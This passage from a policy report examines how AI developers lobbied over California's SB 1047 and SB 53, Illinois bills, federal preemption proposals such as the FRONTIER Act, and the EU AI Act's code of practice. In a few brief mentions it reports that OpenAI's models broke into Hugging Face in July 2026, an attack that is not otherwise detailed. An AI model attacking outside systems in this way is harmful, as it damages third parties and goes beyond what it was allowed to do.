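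| Provision | Who asked | Outcome | Another plausible cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **SB 1047:** Frontier Model Division | Anthropic, to abolish it | Abolished; main powers moved | Yes: budget deficit |
| Penalties before any harm | Anthropic, to limit them | Limited; court orders still possible | Yes: other critics shared the concern |
| Quality of safety plan affects liability | Anthropic, to add it | Added | Less likely: a specific request |
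| Uniform pricing | Anthropic and start-ups, to delete it | Deleted | Yes: unrelated to safety |
| Identity checks on cloud customers | Anthropic, to delete them | Kept | – |
| The whole bill | OpenAI and Meta, against it | Vetoed | Yes: the governor's objections, members of Congress |
| **SB 53:** 15 days to report incidents | Anthropic, in 2024 | Adopted in 2025 | Yes: EU law uses the same period |
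| Audits from 2030 | Opponents | Deleted | Yes: the governor, too few auditors |
| $10 million maximum penalty | Opponents | Cut to $1 million | Yes: the governor |
| Whistleblower protection for contractors | Anthropic in 2024, opponents in 2025 | Deleted | Yes: fit with existing labour law |
| Credit for following other frameworks | OpenAI | Federal incident rules only | Yes: avoiding duplication |
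| **RAISE Act:** ban on releasing dangerous models | Not clear | Deleted | Yes: the governor, consistency with California |

The order of events can rule out some explanations, as it does for OpenAI's letter and the August 2024 amendments. But a close match in wording can be misleading. Anthropic asked for 15 days to report incidents, and California later adopted that deadline. The EU AI Act also gives providers of high-risk systems 15 days to report serious incidents, so Wiener and Anthropic could each have taken the figure from there.

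The number of successful requests is a poor measure of how much a company gained. Uniform pricing and liability each take up one row, though liability for a catastrophe could cost a developer billions. Companies can also ask for more than they expect to get, and legislators can include provisions they plan to trade away, so Anthropic's "halfway" depends on where both sides chose to start.

The letters also leave out private meetings, which may matter most for the companies that say least in public. They also don't show how much the companies influenced Newsom's veto of SB 1047. If he would have vetoed any bill with a standard of care, industry pressure made no difference to whether SB 53 included one. But if he vetoed SB 1047 because of that pressure, industry shaped all of SB 53 before anyone drafted it.

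### Bills that developers backed in 2026

By 2026 developers were also publicly supporting state bills. OpenAI, for example, wrote to Newsom in August to support SB 1119, a California bill on children's use of companion chatbots. In Illinois, OpenAI and Anthropic backed different bills on catastrophic harm.

State senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, introduced SB 3444 in February 2026, and OpenAI endorsed it in April. According to PPC Land (2026), the bill would protect frontier developers from civil liability when someone uses a model to cause a catastrophe, such as killing or seriously injuring at least 100 people or doing at least $1 billion in property damage. To qualify, a developer must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly and must have published safety and transparency reports (Tolomia, 2026, *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits*).

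Someone who sues over an accident usually has to show only that the defendant was negligent, or careless. SB 3444 would raise that standard to recklessness, which involves ignoring a known danger. If a developer carelessly skipped a test that would have revealed the problem, the victims of the resulting catastrophe could not recover damages. Taken literally, the bill would let victims sue a careless developer if its model caused 50 deaths but not if it caused 100.

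Under SB 3444, publishing the required reports would also help a developer avoid liability, whereas under SB 1047 a poor safety plan would have counted against a developer in court. Supporters could reply that no company can insure itself against unlimited losses, and that protection from liability encourages disclosure. The disclosure argument is weaker for developers that California already requires to publish much of the same information.

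Anthropic backed SB 3261 instead. Fortune (2026) reports that the bill would require developers to publish a safety and child protection plan and would set up an incident reporting system. It would also make them liable if a model caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress. Much of the bill resembles what Anthropic already did, but the liability for harm to children would add a legal risk that SB 53 does not create.

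OpenAI's endorsement doesn't show that it wrote SB 3444 or asked Cunningham to introduce it. The experts Fortune consulted thought the bill was unlikely to pass and called it a markedly weak approach for a state that had led on AI regulation.

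## Moving the decision to Washington: the fight over federal preemption

A developer that dislikes a state's rules can lobby that state, or it can ask the federal government to stop states from making such rules. When federal law overrides state law, lawyers call it preemption. It rests on the clause of the US Constitution that makes federal law supreme. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2023) describes two forms. In express preemption, a federal statute or regulation says which state laws it overrides. In implied preemption, a court infers the override, for example because a company could not obey both laws.

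### One audit rule under four arrangements

Suppose a state requires a developer to hire an outside auditor every year, and Congress is considering requiring an audit every two years. Stricter state rules stand if Congress makes its rule a floor, but not if it makes it a ceiling. A moratorium would block the state rule without replacing it. The table shows how many audits the developer would need over six years, assuming that one audit can satisfy both governments and that the moratorium lasts all six years.

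| | If one state requires annual audits | If no state requires audits |
|---|---|---|
| No federal law | 6 | 0 |
| Federal floor | 6 | 3 |
| Federal ceiling | 3 | 3 |
| Moratorium | 0 | 0 |

A strict state's rule matters beyond its borders because a developer usually offers the same model across the country. If federal law sets only a floor, the strictest state effectively sets the national standard. Illinois, for instance, can require the largest developers to undergo audits even though California and New York dropped their audit requirements. A developer that wants to avoid audits therefore has to defeat them in every state, whereas under a federal ceiling it has to win only in Washington.

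If Congress also chose annual audits, the floor and the ceiling would both produce six audits. The results would differ again as soon as a state wanted more, such as an audit before each new model's release. Who decides can therefore matter more than any clause in a bill, because it also affects future rules.

### The Senate vote and the executive order

In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to add a moratorium on state AI laws to President Trump's tax and spending bill. The House version would have barred states for ten years from enforcing laws that regulate AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. Bloomberg Government's *State Policymakers On Guard Against Future Federal AI Preemption* (2025) reports that technology leaders backed the idea. It also cites the consumer group Public Citizen, which counted at least 200 state laws that the moratorium would have blocked, on subjects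 from deepfakes to self-driving vehicles.

Meta, Google and OpenAI wanted Congress to block state AI laws. Anthropic's Dario Amodei opposed the moratorium in a *New York Times* essay in June 2025, but he did not oppose preemption itself. He wanted a federal transparency standard that could then replace state laws.

On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. The margin overstates Senate opposition to preemption, since even Ted Cruz, who had championed the moratorium, voted to remove it once its support had collapsed. By November, Republicans were circulating new preemption language, according to *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025).

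The White House then tried to preempt state AI laws without Congress. Executive Order 14365, which Trump signed on 11 December 2025, told the attorney general to set up a task force whose only job is to challenge these laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for funds from a federal broadband programme that were not needed to build networks. The order did not repeal any state law. Alan Butler, head of the civil liberties group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), argued that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

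In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, sought comments on a policy statement that relied on implied preemption. Under the statement, federal law would override a state law like Colorado's AI Act wherever the two conflict. EPIC replied that the commission has no power to preempt state law. Either way, a court would have to accept the commission's theory before any state lost a law.

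### Pressure on individual states

Federal officials can influence a state without overriding its laws. In Utah, the Republican legislator Doug Fiefia introduced a frontier AI bill in 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill died in the state Senate after a letter from the administration. Despite this dispute, Fiefia then unseated a sitting state senator.

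The Justice Department and xAI both sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which dealt mainly with discrimination by automated systems. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement based on notifying people. EPIC said the new law removed many safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits probably added to the pressure to replace the act, but Polis had voiced doubts about it when he signed it, and the legislature had already amended it once.

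In Connecticut, by contrast, Governor Ned Lamont signed SB 5, a broad AI bill, over the objections of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group whose members include Google and Meta. The CCIA had opposed the bill at a hearing in March 2026, and in May it asked Lamont for a veto, warning of a "fragmented regulatory environment".

### The $600 billion estimate

Trade groups mostly argue for preemption on cost grounds. In November 2025 CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), about $561 billion of that would come from extra tax revenue rather than spending cuts, because Wagener expects businesses to adopt AI faster.

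The estimate therefore depends on how much state laws slow adoption, how much more productive AI makes the businesses that adopt it, and how much of the resulting growth the government collects in tax. CCIA supplied its own assumptions about adoption and productivity. Those assumptions have to be large, because federal taxes equal roughly 17% of national output, so $561 billion in revenue implies about $3.3 trillion in additional output. The total would fall to about $320 billion if state laws slowed adoption half as much as Wagener assumes, and to about $39 billion if they didn't slow it at all.

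Some laws could even have the opposite effect, since a hospital or bank may adopt AI sooner if it trusts that somebody has checked the product. A full estimate would also subtract the harm that state laws prevent and the cost of any federal rules that replaced them.

Wagener counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which states enacted 131. Few of those concern catastrophic risk from frontier models. Even if the $600 billion figure were right for AI laws in general, it would be a poor guide to the effect of a bill that displaced only the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. Complying with several different laws does cost developers something, but three statutes that mostly require disclosure seem unlikely to hold back trillions of dollars in output.

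### The Great American AI Act

In March 2026 the White House published a legislative framework that asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, praised its urgency, while EPIC called it "light on protection".

Members of Congress disagreed about how to reach one standard. The Future of AI Innovation Act, a Senate bill from Republican Todd Young and Democrat Maria Cantwell, would have a federal testing centre help agencies develop voluntary best practices. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) argues that agencies could then occupy the whole field of AI regulation and preempt state laws by implication. A court might not accept this argument, because a voluntary practice creates no duty that a state law could conflict with.

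The Great American AI Act, the June draft by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, used express preemption. Obernolte, a Republican, had supported the 2025 moratorium and spent months looking for a Democratic partner. Trahan wrote that Anthropic's April announcement of Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking ability, moved her to join him. She accepted broad preemption, and he accepted federal duties on frontier developers, including published safety frameworks, incident reports and outside audits. In Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), a safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

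The draft would have barred states for three years from "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. States could still have applied general laws and regulated what happens after a company deploys a model. Bullock (2026) explains in *Congress Should Do Something* that this distinction is hard to maintain because the draft defined development to include training, fine-tuning and deciding whether a model is safe enough to release, and because courts often look at what a state law does, whatever its wording. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, for example, the Supreme Court held that a federal law on slaughterhouses preempted a California ban on certain meat sales because the ban worked as a command to slaughterhouses.

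A court might strike down a state law that forbids chatbots to have sexual conversations with children. The law appears to regulate the company that operates the chatbot, but if that company could obey only by retraining its model, the court might decide that the law regulates development. Bullock thinks the draft would almost certainly have preempted parts of Texas, California and Colorado law that have nothing to do with catastrophic risk, and might have reached child safety laws such as Idaho's. He called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but judged that it would do more harm than good as written.

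### The FRONTIER Act and OpenAI's support

Seven weeks later Obernolte and Trahan introduced the frontier safety parts as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. Its narrower preemption clause would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. States would keep their general laws, protections for minors, rules for companies and people who use AI, and control over their own purchasing.

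The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says that the clause targets closely related state laws, and names those of California, New York and Illinois as examples. However, a court could read the word "new" as protecting obligations that states had already imposed. States would have lost authority over fewer matters than under the June draft, but the loss might have been permanent. The summary mentions no end date, whereas the June draft's preemption would have expired after three years.

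Developers would have taken on heavier duties in return. Companies with revenue above $50 million that had spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years would need an annual compliance audit. A federally licensed verifier would also continually assess whether safeguards were adequate at companies with revenue above $5 billion and $10 billion in such spending. The commerce secretary could temporarily suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer that broke the audit or reporting rules could owe up to $1 million per violation per day. The maximum penalty for a 30-day breach would be $30 million, compared with $1 million under SB 53 if a court treated the breach as a single violation.

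The June draft had included whistleblower protections for employees, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objected in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the new bill gave whistleblowers no way to report violations, though the group still thought it better than the June draft.

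On 15 September 2026 OpenAI's Chris Lehane told lawmakers that the company supported parts of the bill, including independent audits. According to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, this was the first time OpenAI had backed a federal mandate for outside assessment of developers' work. Its support is evidence that the company wants more from preemption than an escape from regulation, since a firm with only that aim would have had no reason to accept audits, which SB 53 does not require.

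OpenAI was giving up less than it might seem. Illinois had already adopted an audit requirement, so the company could expect audits whether or not Congress acted. Its own models had broken into Hugging Face two months earlier, which made opposition to outside checks harder to defend. The bill that Lehane praised in part would still have barred states from adding to its audit requirements, so his support doesn't show whether OpenAI would accept the same audits without that limit.

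### The case for one national rule

Bullock's main argument for federal law is that Washington can do things states can't. Illinois, for example, requires audits that follow generally accepted standards, but the industry is new and has few such standards, and the law gives no agency explicit power to write them. The developer chooses and pays its auditor, so auditors may compete by demanding less, and little except the risk of a later lawsuit would discourage a developer from hiring the most lenient one. A federal agency could license auditors, set rules on conflicts of interest and remove auditors who approve everything.

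The same applies to disclosure. Bullock describes the framework that xAI published under SB 53 as bare and cursory, but it may well comply with the law, because California has no realistic way to demand the detail found in competitors' frameworks. The June draft would have let the Commerce Department set a minimum standard of quality.

National security is another reason. Serious risks from AI may require secret intelligence, large technical staffs and quick decisions, and a government can't build that capacity in the middle of a crisis. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's model Fable 5, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from the public. Bullock objects that officials improvised with powers meant for other purposes and gave the company no due process, though he does not say whether the decision was right. A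 statute could specify when the government may stop a model and how the developer can appeal.

Leaving the matter to states also raises a democratic objection. If the strictest state sets the standard for the country, people in Ohio or Georgia live under a rule made by legislators they can't vote out, whereas Congress at least represents everyone the rule affects.

### The case for state rules

States have passed frontier AI laws, but Congress has not. Bullock wants a federal law but warns that a weak one with broad preemption could lock in 2026 standards while models become more dangerous. He worries more about preemption blocking the laws states would otherwise pass in 2027, 2028 and 2029 than about it canceling existing ones. A three-year limit on preemption reduces this danger only if Congress lets the preemption expire.

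State laws also give Congress something to copy. The June draft took some of its transparency provisions almost word for word from SB 53. If the 2025 moratorium had passed, California could not have enforced that law, and Obernolte and Trahan would have had less practical experience to draw on. Illinois's experience may show whether outside audits work before Congress requires them nationwide.

A ceiling also means that if developers persuade one federal official to neglect the rules, no state can make up for it. This is a realistic concern, since Bullock notes that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had generally signalled scepticism about AI safety, and the June draft would have relied heavily on his department. Even well-meaning officials could leave a gap in audits, because the FRONTIER Act gives the government 180 days to write its rules for verifiers, who would then need licences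 before starting work. If state audit laws lapsed on the day the bill took effect, developers might face no outside audits for a year or more.

The two cases are easier to reconcile than the public argument suggests. Bullock would accept what he calls one-to-one preemption, in which Congress displaces state audit, transparency and incident laws only by enacting strong federal versions of the same duties. The July bill came close to that and let state attorneys general help enforce the federal rules. But unlike a federal floor, which would let states set stricter rules, the bill could not protect against a federal government that stopped enforcing its own rules or never updated them.

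### From a ceiling to a floor

On 19 November 2026 Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act that would turn the preemption clause into a floor, preserving state laws more protective than the federal one and preempting weaker ones. Someone would still have to decide which laws are more protective. If a state required audits twice as often but let developers pick unlicensed auditors, a developer could argue in court that the state's law protects the public less. Companies might also object that a floor leaves them with the same variety of state rules as before, plus a federal one.

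The table follows the proposals in order.

| Proposal | What states would lose | What developers would owe in return | Positions on the industry side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, July 2025 | Most AI-specific laws, for ten years | Nothing | Technology leaders in favour; Anthropic against |
| Executive order, December 2025 | Some federal grants; laws only if courts agree | Nothing | xAI brought its own suit against Colorado |
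| White House framework, March 2026 | Rules stricter than a light national standard | Little | CCIA welcomed it |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Laws on developing models, for three years | Frameworks, incident reports, audits | A technology trade association praised it |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | New duties in three areas, with no stated end | The same, with daily fines and emergency orders | OpenAI backed parts of it |
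| Updated FRONTIER Act, November 2026 | Only laws weaker than the federal one | Full text still to come | CCIA still arguing for a single standard |

Industry did much to set the agenda. The main proposals of these two years all included limits on the states, either alone or paired with federal safety duties, although Congress could have debated those duties on their own. But developers and their trade groups did not get what they first asked for. The moratorium would have required nothing of them in return. By July 2026, a narrower preemption clause came with requirements that included audits and daily fines, and four months later even that clause was in doubt.

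Lobbying was only part of the reason. Mythos and the attack on Hugging Face also made it harder to argue that frontier AI needed no oversight. In September, ten members of Congress from both parties cited the attack when they urged House leaders to act, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026). Developers still benefited, because Congress imposed no federal duties while it argued, and the threat of federal action may have helped to weaken or stop laws in Colorado and Utah.

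In early December 2026, the FRONTIER Act had not become law. In September, LegiScan listed it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. That month, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 AI bills to clear committee had reached the House floor. Trahan's office had promised the full text of the new version but had not released it by 29 November. If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

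Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January (Smith, 2026, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*). This improves the prospects of a federal floor. But Londono (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that any bill must also survive a veto by a president whose administration wants light regulation. Congress can override a veto only with two-thirds of both chambers. For a floor to become law, Trump would therefore probably have to sign a bill that leaves SB 53 and stricter state laws in force, nine months after his White House asked for a single, minimally burdensome standard.

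## The EU AI Act and its code of practice

In the United States, developers have fought over which government should write the rules. The European Union has a single AI law for all its member states, so developers there argue mostly about the documents that fill in its details. The AI Act, for example, requires companies to evaluate their most capable models but not to involve outsiders. The code of practice for general-purpose models adds outside evaluators. In August 2026 the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, began asking developers how much access those evaluators get. A developer that loses an argument over the law can try again when experts draft the code and when officials decide how to apply it.

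### OpenAI's 2022 white paper

The Commission's original 2021 proposal regulated AI mainly by use. Software for a "high-risk" purpose, such as screening job applicants, would face strict requirements on transparency, record-keeping and human oversight. Legislators then had to decide what to do about general-purpose models, which customers can use for almost anything.

*OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) describes OpenAI's efforts to influence that decision, which came to light through freedom of information requests. Three employees met Commission officials in June 2022 and, according to the official record, were concerned that the law would treat general-purpose systems as high-risk. In a seven-page white paper sent to officials that September, the company argued that GPT-3, its main language model at the time, was not a high-risk system in itself, although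 customers could use it in high-risk ways. OpenAI asked legislators to drop an amendment that would have classed a system as high-risk if its output could pass for human work. It also wanted to be able to update its systems quickly for safety reasons without a new official assessment, and wanted minor uses, such as drafting job descriptions, to be exempt.

The European Parliament adopted its version of the law in June 2023. It left out the amendment that OpenAI opposed and did not treat general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk. Instead, it set a shorter list of duties for "foundation models", which are powerful models trained on large amounts of data. It also exempted systems that merely assist human decisions. An analyst at the campaign group Access Now said this exemption "very much meets the wishes of OpenAI".

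The exemption is the best evidence of OpenAI's influence because it resembles a specific request the company made. The rest of the Act is harder to attribute to OpenAI. Google and Microsoft had also argued that the strictest duties should fall on companies that apply AI to a risky purpose. ChatGPT came out two months after the white paper, and legislators created the foundation model category in response, which OpenAI says it supported. OpenAI also says that policymakers had asked for its views.

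The company had a reasonable point, since a model that mostly helps people write emails doesn't need all the safeguards of hiring software. But moving the duties to the companies that build on a model leaves them responsible for something they can't fully inspect.

### The French, German and Italian proposal

Parliament then had to agree on a text with the member states' governments. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper proposing "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for foundation models. Each developer would have had to publish a description of its model's abilities and limits, but would have faced no penalties at first. The three governments wanted the law to regulate uses of AI rather than the underlying technology. Their resistance stalled the talks, and Parliament's negotiators walked out of one meeting.

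Two European developers had pressed for this position. The French company Mistral, then less than a year old, argued that the law should cover products instead of models. Its adviser Cédric O, a former digital minister, knew the French government well. Aleph Alpha, based in Heidelberg, made a similar case in Germany. Both could present light rules as a way to help Europe compete with American companies. Google and OpenAI could hardly have made that argument, though they would have benefited from the same exemption.

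The governments' position closely matched what the companies had lobbied for, but France and Germany also wanted successful AI companies at home and might have resisted binding rules without any lobbying. In February 2024, soon after the member states had approved the final compromise, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft. Some members of Parliament complained that Mistral had argued for European independence when it was about to partner with a large American company.

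Negotiators reached that compromise in December 2023 after a session of about 36 hours.

| | Parliament, June 2023 | France, Germany and Italy, November 2023 | Agreed law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | All foundation models | All foundation models | All general-purpose models, with extra duties for the most capable |
| Main duties | Assess risks, prevent illegal output, disclose copyrighted training data | Describe the model publicly and follow a code of conduct | All: documentation and a copyright policy. Most capable: evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports, security |
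| Penalties | Fines | None at first | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The law assumes that a model poses "systemic risk", and so carries the extra duties, if its training took more than 10^25 operations. *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl, says that the deal severely weakened most of the binding obligations. That is fair compared with Parliament's text, which put risk duties on every foundation model. But developers did worse than they would have under the three governments' paper, because the duties are binding and carry fines. The idea of a code survived, but as a way to meet legal duties instead of a substitute for them.

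### Who took part in drafting the code

The AI Office appointed 13 independent experts to chair the drafting. They published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and the final code came out on 10 July 2025, more than two months late. Nearly 400 organisations took part, including developers, publishers, universities and civil liberties groups.

The chairs held workshops that only model providers could attend, and according to Corporate Europe Observatory, 15 American companies made up nearly half of the reported invitation list. The other 350 or so organisations attended large online meetings where they could not unmute themselves or post comments. They submitted questions in advance and voted on them, and officials usually considered the ten most popular. Participants told the group that nobody circulated the promised minutes of the provider workshops. Civil society organisations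 did not get a workshop until after the third draft, when officials told them that only minor changes were still possible.

Access seems to have become more unequal towards the end. Tech Policy Press' *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* reported that a few leading US companies had private meetings and saw the latest text when others could not.

The Commission did not answer Corporate Europe Observatory's questions before the group published its report in April 2025, but the chairs had been open about the workshops. In the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), they listed the workshops, a survey and working group meetings as ways to give feedback, and said that earlier feedback had led to substantial changes. The AI Act itself gives developers a privileged role by letting the AI Office invite model providers to help draw up codes, while civil society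 and academics "may support the process". Jimmy Farrell, of the think tank Pour Demain, suggested that the arrangement could be seen as a compromise, because the law did not require the office to include civil society at all. Google, by contrast, complained to the Commission in January 2025 that other participants heavily outnumbered developers.

Meeting developers separately is defensible, because they know best which tests are feasible and might not discuss security in front of hundreds of people. Withholding the minutes is harder to defend, because a university researcher who knew that a company had called a test impossible could have told the chairs if the company was wrong.

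Corporate Europe Observatory also objected to the consultants who helped the AI Office run the process. The lead firm, Wavestone, had worked with Microsoft and won a Microsoft partner award in 2024. People familiar with the work said the consultants prepared meetings and summarised written comments. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the group that such ties were not automatically a conflict of interest but could be a political problem. The group's investigation did not show that any summary favoured a client.

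### Discrimination and outside evaluation

The code's second draft divided risks into systemic risks, which developers of the most capable models had to assess and reduce, and additional risks, which they only had to consider. The draft classed "large-scale, illegal discrimination" as a systemic risk. Google and Microsoft asked in identical words for it to become optional, according to lobbying papers seen by Corporate Europe Observatory, and the third draft made it optional.

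This sequence points to influence, and the identical wording suggests that the two competitors coordinated. But according to Gilbert + Tobin's *EU's general purpose AI code*, the drafters' stated reason was that a developer can't know all the ways customers will use its model, so the companies that build products on the model should answer for human rights violations. Developers had long made the same argument, and the chairs could have found it persuasive on its merits. That would still be influence, but most people would find it less troubling than a concession made to win a signature.

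The final code partly reversed the change. It lists four risks that developers must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A developer must also look for other systemic risks from its model, including risks to fundamental rights. Assessing discrimination risks could therefore become compulsory again for a particular model, but the developer makes the first judgement about whether it should.

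The requirement for outside evaluation survived better. The third draft required developers to obtain an independent assessment before releasing one of the most capable models, unless they could show the model was safe enough without it. The final code keeps this requirement, with two main exceptions. A developer can skip outside evaluation if its model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the full process, or if it searches early for qualified evaluators, for example with a public call lasting 20 working days, and finds none. The first exception relies on the developer's own comparison of the models, and the second could excuse a developer that offers terms no good evaluator would accept. Even so, the code goes further than SB 53 on outside evaluation.

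Companies fought hardest over copyright. A participant from a nonprofit told Corporate Europe Observatory that the industry's resistance to outside evaluation was "nothing compared to what we have seen on copyright". The third draft replaced a duty to check the copyright status of other parties' datasets with a duty to "make reasonable efforts" to obtain information about them. The chairs also dropped the performance indicators that would have helped outsiders measure compliance, although the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes stronger reporting commitments as their replacement.

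### Why a voluntary code gives developers leverage

The drafters needed developers to sign. A company deciding whether to do so would compare two costs and sign if

*cost of following the code < cost of proving compliance another way.*

If following the code would cost a developer €30 million and proving compliance with the Act independently would cost €40 million, the drafters could add requirements costing up to €10 million before the developer had a financial reason to refuse to sign. Developers also weigh reputation and legal risk, but a similar limit still applies. In early 2025 the cost of proving compliance independently was hard to estimate because the AI Office could not fine anyone until August 2026, so developers could credibly threaten not to sign.

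Meta's chief lobbyist said that the company would not sign the code of practice without major changes, and Google cast doubt on its own participation. In a confidential paper, Meta called the second draft a threat to innovation. Birhane and colleagues also often found this argument in news coverage that included the AI Act negotiations. One civil society participant told Corporate Europe Observatory that the code would be "a joke" without the companies' signatures.

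The US government also put pressure on the Commission. Its mission to the EU wrote to object to the code, according to *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025). The Commission's priorities had also changed since the Act passed. The European Parliament's research service noted that the code had to clarify the law at a time when the Commission wanted to cut red tape and catch up with competitors (EPRS, 2025). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, promised in February 2025 that the code would bring no extra burden, a week after Meta and Google criticised it.

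Brando Benifei, one of the two members who led Parliament's work on the Act, thought the final code contained some worthwhile protections for fundamental rights and copyright. But in a statement quoted in IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*, he said that developers had "obtained important concessions" and now had no excuse for failing to uphold the code.

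### Who signed and what refusal costs

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 full signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral and Aleph Alpha. xAI accepted only the safety and security chapter and called the copyright part an overreach. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No leading Chinese developer, such as DeepSeek or Alibaba, is on the list.

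xAI's choice makes it hard to argue that the safety chapter was too demanding for a frontier developer. It also suggests that putting safety and copyright in separate chapters won a safety commitment that a single document might have lost.

Companies can legally refuse to sign the code. Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI* explains that it creates no new legal obligations, and the Act binds Meta whether or not it signs. A company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies, which the Commission says involves more paperwork and less legal certainty. The Commission must also take commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine, so a signatory that violates the Act may pay less. But signing doesn't give a company a presumption of conformity, which only harmonised standards can provide, according to EPRS's *AI Act* (2025).

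Signatories also have an opportunity to influence what the code means in practice now that the public drafting has ended. They have set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, that discusses how to apply the code consistently. Meta gave up its place in those discussions by not signing.

### What the Digital Omnibus delayed

In July 2025 a group of large European companies, including Mistral, asked the Commission for a two-year pause in the Act's main obligations for high-risk systems and general-purpose models. The Commission refused at first, but in November it proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that granted much of the request for high-risk systems.

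Parliament approved the final version in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). The Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted it on 29 June, and it took effect on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk rules would have applied (dates from Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*).

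The AI Act sets separate duties for AI systems and general-purpose models. If a company sells software that ranks job applicants, the software is a high-risk system. The language model inside it, which may come from another company, is a general-purpose model.

| | High-risk systems | General-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| Original start of duties | August 2026, or August 2027 for AI built into regulated products such as lifts | August 2025 |
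| Start after the Omnibus | December 2027, or August 2028 for regulated products | Unchanged |
| Start of fines for model providers | – | August 2026, unchanged |

Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes eight main changes, none of which delays a duty on general-purpose models. The companies and US officials who wanted to pause the model rules did not succeed. Frontier developers still gain something, because many of their customers build high-risk systems and now have longer to prepare, as do developers that sell such systems themselves.

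Officially, the delay happened because the technical standards for high-risk systems were not ready. This is credible, since the standards bodies had missed two deadlines, but lobbying could also have been a cause. The changes didn't satisfy critics of the Act either, such as the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo, who thinks it regulates too much. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), she calls the changes more cosmetic than real and says that Brussels mainly bought itself time.

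The Omnibus strengthened supervision of some products. It made the AI Office the only supervisor of AI systems that run on a model from the same company, which would include OpenAI's ChatGPT, and clarified the Office's powers to carry out inspections. Developers of these systems gain a single regulator instead of national authorities in up to 27 countries. This also makes influence over that regulator more valuable, which was one of Dean Ball's objections to a central AI agency.

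### The first use of the enforcement powers

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents, test models, order a company to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw a model. A developer with annual turnover of $50 billion could be fined up to $1.5 billion, 1,500 times the maximum for one violation of SB 53. But the office has few people to use these powers. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

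The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, describes supervision before August as very cooperative. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how the most advanced developers prevented people or AI systems from stealing their models, how much access they gave outside evaluators, and how they monitored models after release. More than 30 companies also received questions about copyright. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, a company that ignores a request can receive a second one, and then a fine if it still doesn't answer.

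The attack on Hugging Face in July was the office's first hard case. Benifei complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). In September, a Commission spokesman told developers to "get their house in order" and said the Commission could recall models in extreme cases, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026).

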